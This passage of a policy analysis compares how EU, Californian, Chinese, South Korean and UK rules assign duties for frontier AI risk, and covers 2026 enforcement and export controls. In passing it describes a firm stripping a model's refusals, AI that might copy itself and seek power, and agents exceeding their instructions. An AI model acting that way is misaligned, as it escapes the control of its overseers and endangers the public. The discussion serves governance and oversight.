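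China's rules deal with Firm B better. Firm B opened a public chatbot, so it is a service provider however little computing power it used, and it should expect to file the modified model. But if it had published the modified weights without offering a service, those rules would probably not impose duties on anyone either.

In California, Lab A should consider this danger before release, because SB 53 covers foreseeable catastrophic risks from deploying a model, and someone removing the model's refusals is easy to foresee. Firm B, which removes them, has no duty under SB 53.

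In the foreign developer's case, the EU puts all the model duties on Lab A, because the Act has no importer role for models. D can sell access without checking whether Lab A has tested anything. The Commission must therefore enforce the Act against a company abroad, though it can restrict access to the model in Europe if Lab A refuses to cooperate. SB 53 has no exception for foreign developers, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets or business in the United States. South Korea can require larger foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country, which at least gives the ministry a local contact.

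### Whether China's rules miss developers

China's rules on service providers also cover some developers, so critics are only partly right that such rules miss the companies that create the risk. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights but also offers the models through a website and a programming interface. This makes it a service provider, so it must satisfy the regulator before it launches a public service.

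Such a check comes earlier than anything in SB 53, which lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release. Companies can plan for the Chinese procedure because its requirements are public, as Hogue-Spears points out in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, and by April 2025 providers had filed 346 generative AI services.

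The weakness is that the regulator mainly assesses content, such as whether the chatbot produces illegal or politically forbidden answers. A model could pass by refusing to give such answers and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Refusals to explain bomb-making reduce misuse, but they are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it runs as an agent.

Hogue-Spears argues that regulators could add tests of models' hacking and autonomous abilities to the existing filing without a new law. They would need standards for which models to test and what evidence to demand. This seems plausible, because inspectors can already ask for training data and details of the algorithm. But the filing wouldn't cover a lab that only publishes weights unless regulators also changed what triggers it.

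Chinese officials have so far chosen not to crack down on open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that they didn't regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models have spread Chinese technology around the world, which gives the government a strong reason to tolerate some danger.

### Signs of change in China

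Concordia AI's measurements suggest that the danger is growing quickly. The organisation calculates risk indices that rise with a model's dangerous abilities and fall with its safeguards. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covered the first results in 2025, reported that the highest index had risen over the previous year by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for hacking, 38% for biology and 50% for loss of control. Concordia AI launched a second version of its monitoring platform on 19 July 2026, and the organisation's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

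Some of that jump may come from changes in method between the two versions. The monitoring also includes American models, so its results don't show how well Chinese regulation works. But an earlier report, for the first quarter of 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. A filing system built around content is poorly suited to addressing loss of control.

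Chinese officials have become more explicit about such risks. According to AsiaOne, the safety framework issued in September 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance already mentioned AI that might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

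President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum* calls the speech his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but questions whether it shows concern about AI pursuing its own goals. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's statements do not bind developers. AI Safety in China noted that a standards body's guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

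Some companies have gone further than the rules. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires it to approve a model's online service and its open weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It will compare each candidate model with the strongest one already available for download and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the policy can restrict the release of weights.

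Comparing a model with what attackers already have makes sense for a single release, because a model that gives them nothing new adds little danger. But if every lab did this, each could cite the others' releases to justify its own, and the accepted level of risk would gradually rise. DeepSeek can also change the policy at any time.

EU law may have had some influence here. The policy's title uses the Act's term "systemic risk", and the areas that Concordia AI tested for DeepSeek (hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control) closely match those in the EU's code of practice. If EU law did have an influence, a European duty on developers has led to safety tests in China that Chinese rules don't require.

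### Whether developer laws are enough

Laws like SB 53 place obligations for frontier risk on the right company and apply before release. Their weakness is that they rely on disclosure. Lab A could publish an honest assessment that its model substantially helps people make weapons, follow its own lenient framework, and release the model anyway, because SB 53 gives California officials no power to stop it.

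Most of the stricter ideas have not become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine frontier frameworks and finds that only the modest bills, which resemble what large companies already do, have passed. None of the newer state bills it examined requires a developer to be able to shut a model down completely. California legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order set up only voluntary testing before release, although five large developers have agreements with the government's testing centre.

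The second limit is that the American laws use a computing threshold and don't consider what a model can do. If a competitor found a training method four times as efficient as Lab A's, it could match the newer model with 5 × 10^25 operations. That is half the threshold in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, so the competitor would have no frontier duties in any of them. Chinese labs have a strong reason to look for such methods because they have fewer advanced chips than American labs.

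The same model would be at five times the EU's threshold. CSIS also notes that the EU can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, which the states can't do. But the Commission needs evidence about a model's abilities before it can designate it, and a small or foreign developer may have published very little. A computing threshold works badly as the only test, but it is still useful as a first filter because a company knows before training whether it will cross it.

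South Korea also requires the developer to send its risk assessment results to the ministry, but the fines are small and would hardly influence a company that can afford a training run above the threshold.

Laws aimed at users, as in the UK and Colorado, do the least about a model's dangerous knowledge, but they can limit the damage. An energy company required to secure its networks is harder to attack whichever model the attacker uses, and a firm required to supervise its agents is more likely to notice one exceeding its instructions. These duties are a useful second line of defence, particularly against open models whose developers have lost control of the copies. They can't replace testing by the developer, and in the UK, AISI can test a model only if its developer consents.

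### What enforcement shows so far

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or restricted access to any model under the enforcement powers it gained that August. Four months is a short time for a case against a large company, and some enforcement may not be public. The Commission says providers send their incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports through a confidential system. Providers that haven't signed the code of practice must explain how else they intend to comply.

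California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older, general laws, so SB 53's narrow list of incidents and cap on penalties don't limit the suit. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish SB 53's anonymised summaries of incident reports until 2027, so outsiders don't yet know how many companies have reported anything.

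The US government took the most forceful action against a developer so far under export control law, which has no special roles for AI companies. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, as Hogue-Spears describes. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request.

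These events show that a government can stop a hosted model almost at once if it has the legal power and the developer is within its reach. An order like this would have achieved little against weights that people had already downloaded. The order was also crude, since it cut off Anthropic's customers everywhere and was based on who was using the models rather than on whether Anthropic had made them safe.

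China's government has moved in the same direction. In July its commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. By late October China had new AI export controls, though Concordia AI said not to expect them to end open-weight releases.
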